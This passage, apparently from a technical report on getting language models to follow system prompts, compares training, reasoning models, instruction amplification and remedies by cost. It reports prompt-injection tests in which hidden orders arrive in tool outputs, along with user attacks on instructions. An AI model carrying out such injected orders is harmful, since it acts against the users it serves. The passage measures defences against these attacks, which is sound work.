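| Fine-tuning on examples | 64.3 | 29.2 | 50.6 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| DPO on pairs | 77.0 | 83.3 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Examples, then pairs | 83.8 | 81.0 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 78.5 |
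| Examples, pairs and guidance | 85.1 | 83.9 | 68.2 | 86.6 | 79.7 |

Guidance matched DPO on System-IFEval without any training, but training on examples and then on preference pairs beat guidance on every test, most clearly where users attack the instructions. The rules column also overstates the benefit of guidance. Most of the 9.1-point lead over the released model comes from running on different software, and guidance barely helped on the rules test in the experiments that varied its strength. Accounting for the software difference also reduces the gain on the handwritten cases from 10.4 points to 5.8. In addition, the guidance rows report the best of several strengths, chosen on the test itself.

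The choice of training data matters a great deal. Training on examples alone more than halved the score on the distractor test, and training on pairs alone worsened results on the password game. A developer who measured only one kind of compliance could easily ship a model that had become worse at another. The full training reduced general knowledge only slightly, with the score on the MMLU exam questions falling from 68.0% to 66.0%.

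Training also helped against hidden orders, which a poorly chosen mask would amplify. In AgentDojo, these orders appear in the text that an assistant's tools return. On the easiest tasks, the trained model carried out none of the hidden orders, down from 4.2% before training, and completed 28% of user tasks under attack, up from 25%.

Training requires the model's weights, suitable data and a new round of tests. It is worth the effort for rules that stay the same over many requests. For a rule that one user sets for a single answer, the only training that can help is general training in following instructions, which the model's developer has usually done already.

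### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering, follow some system prompts better, but not reliably. In Mu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.8% on System-IFEval and GPT-4o scored 78.1%. DeepSeek R1 and V3 share a base model, but only R1 has training in reasoning. R1 did much better than V3 with distractors (69.0% compared with 48.0%), but hardly better on System-IFEval (74.7% compared with 73.8%). Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model find the relevant instruction in a long conversation.

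Instructions about the reasoning itself are a separate problem. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used ReasonIF, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions to write its reasoning in a certain language, in capitals, without commas or within a word limit. Qwen3-32B did so in only 13% of cases.

In their training method, an editor, which may be a program or another model, finds the first violation in the trace and replaces as little text as possible, on average less than two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor steps in again if necessary. Training then raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, while a penalty keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. The table compares this method with other kinds of training, in percentages. The last column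 shows accuracy on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems without any instruction about the reasoning.

| Training | ReasonIF | New kinds of reasoning instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating whole corrected traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating whole traces by GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
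| Edits collected once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Imitating GPT-5 also produced traces that followed instructions, but it lowered the mathematics score by 18 points. Renewing the edits during training gave the best result on the training instructions, while the fixed set worked better on new ones. The fixed set is therefore the better choice for a developer who doesn't know which instructions users will give.

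Yakovleva and colleagues also trained the model to draft an answer, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if needed. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of a type used in training, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On other types it fell from 93% to 91%, so the improvement did not extend to them. The model was weak at detecting mistakes. It flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about 70 drafts. If a program had reported every violation and the revisions had succeeded equally often, the model would have repaired about 390. That estimate is probably too high, since the model may have flagged mistakes that were easier to fix, but it is still a good reason to use an external check wherever one exists.

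Most tests of amplification have used models that answer directly. Mu and colleagues tested o3-mini and R1 only without guidance. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic experiments by Sanchez and colleagues, in which strong amplification reduced accuracy even though the models reasoned only briefly. In a trace of several thousand tokens, amplification could disturb a calculation at many more points.

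Whether to amplify the trace or the answer probably depends on the instruction. A no-meat rule has to influence the plan. If the trace already plans a beef stew, both runs have that plan in their context, and little of the instruction signal may remain when the answer begins. The signal also shrinks if the trace repeats the rule, because the reference run then has the rule in its context too, but the model will probably follow the rule anyway. A length limit or a closing phrase concerns only the answer, so amplifying the trace would add computation and risk for little benefit.

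Amplifying everything could also apply an instruction in the wrong place. Yakovleva and colleagues describe a model that had to reason in Chinese and answer in English. Once corrections had moved its reasoning into Chinese, the model could write the answer in Chinese too. A developer would have to switch amplification off or change the reference prompt when the model starts its answer.

If fewer than two tokens at the right point can redirect a trace, it may be enough to amplify only its opening, or the sentences where the model makes a plan, which would take less compute. To find out, one could run the same problems with amplification on the trace, the answer, both or neither, and score compliance and correctness separately. If only the answer is amplified, the reference run still has to process the trace, but it can do so all at once, which is much faster than going token by token.

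### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why the model fails to follow the instruction. If the model can't do the task at all, giving the instruction more weight won't help, and a stronger model is the better choice. The table shows the compute each remedy needs relative to one ordinary answer.

| Situation | Try first | Access needed | Cost per answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
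| Fixed format, such as JSON or a list of labels | Grammar on the final answer, after free reasoning | Logits, or a provider's own option | About 1 | Valid form with wrong content |
| Constraint that a program can check | Sample again after a failed check | Any model | 1 plus the failure rate, for up to two attempts | Some prompts never pass |
| Checkable constraint that fails on every attempt | Amplify after a failed check | Logits at every step | 1 plus twice the failure rate | Loss of accuracy at high strength |
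| Tone, persona or reading level, few users | Amplification at a strength of 0.5 to 1 | Logits at every step | About 2 | Overshooting on prompts that already worked |
| Tone, persona or language, busy server | Constant attention boost, or an adapter such as DIAL | Inside of the model | About 1 | Answers that dwell on the instruction |
| Rule that should apply only in some cases, such as refusing off-topic questions | Training on both kinds of case, or amplification against a negative prompt | Weights, or logits at every step | 1 after training, or about 2 | Refusing legitimate requests |
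| Rules that users or hidden orders may attack | Training on examples, then pairs | Weights | 1 after training | Gains on one test and losses on another |
| Instructions about the reasoning itself | Training on small edits | Weights | 1 after training | Weaker results on new kinds of instruction |
| Closed model and no program to check the result | Move or reword the instruction, then compare other models | Text only | 1 | A judge model that misses violations |
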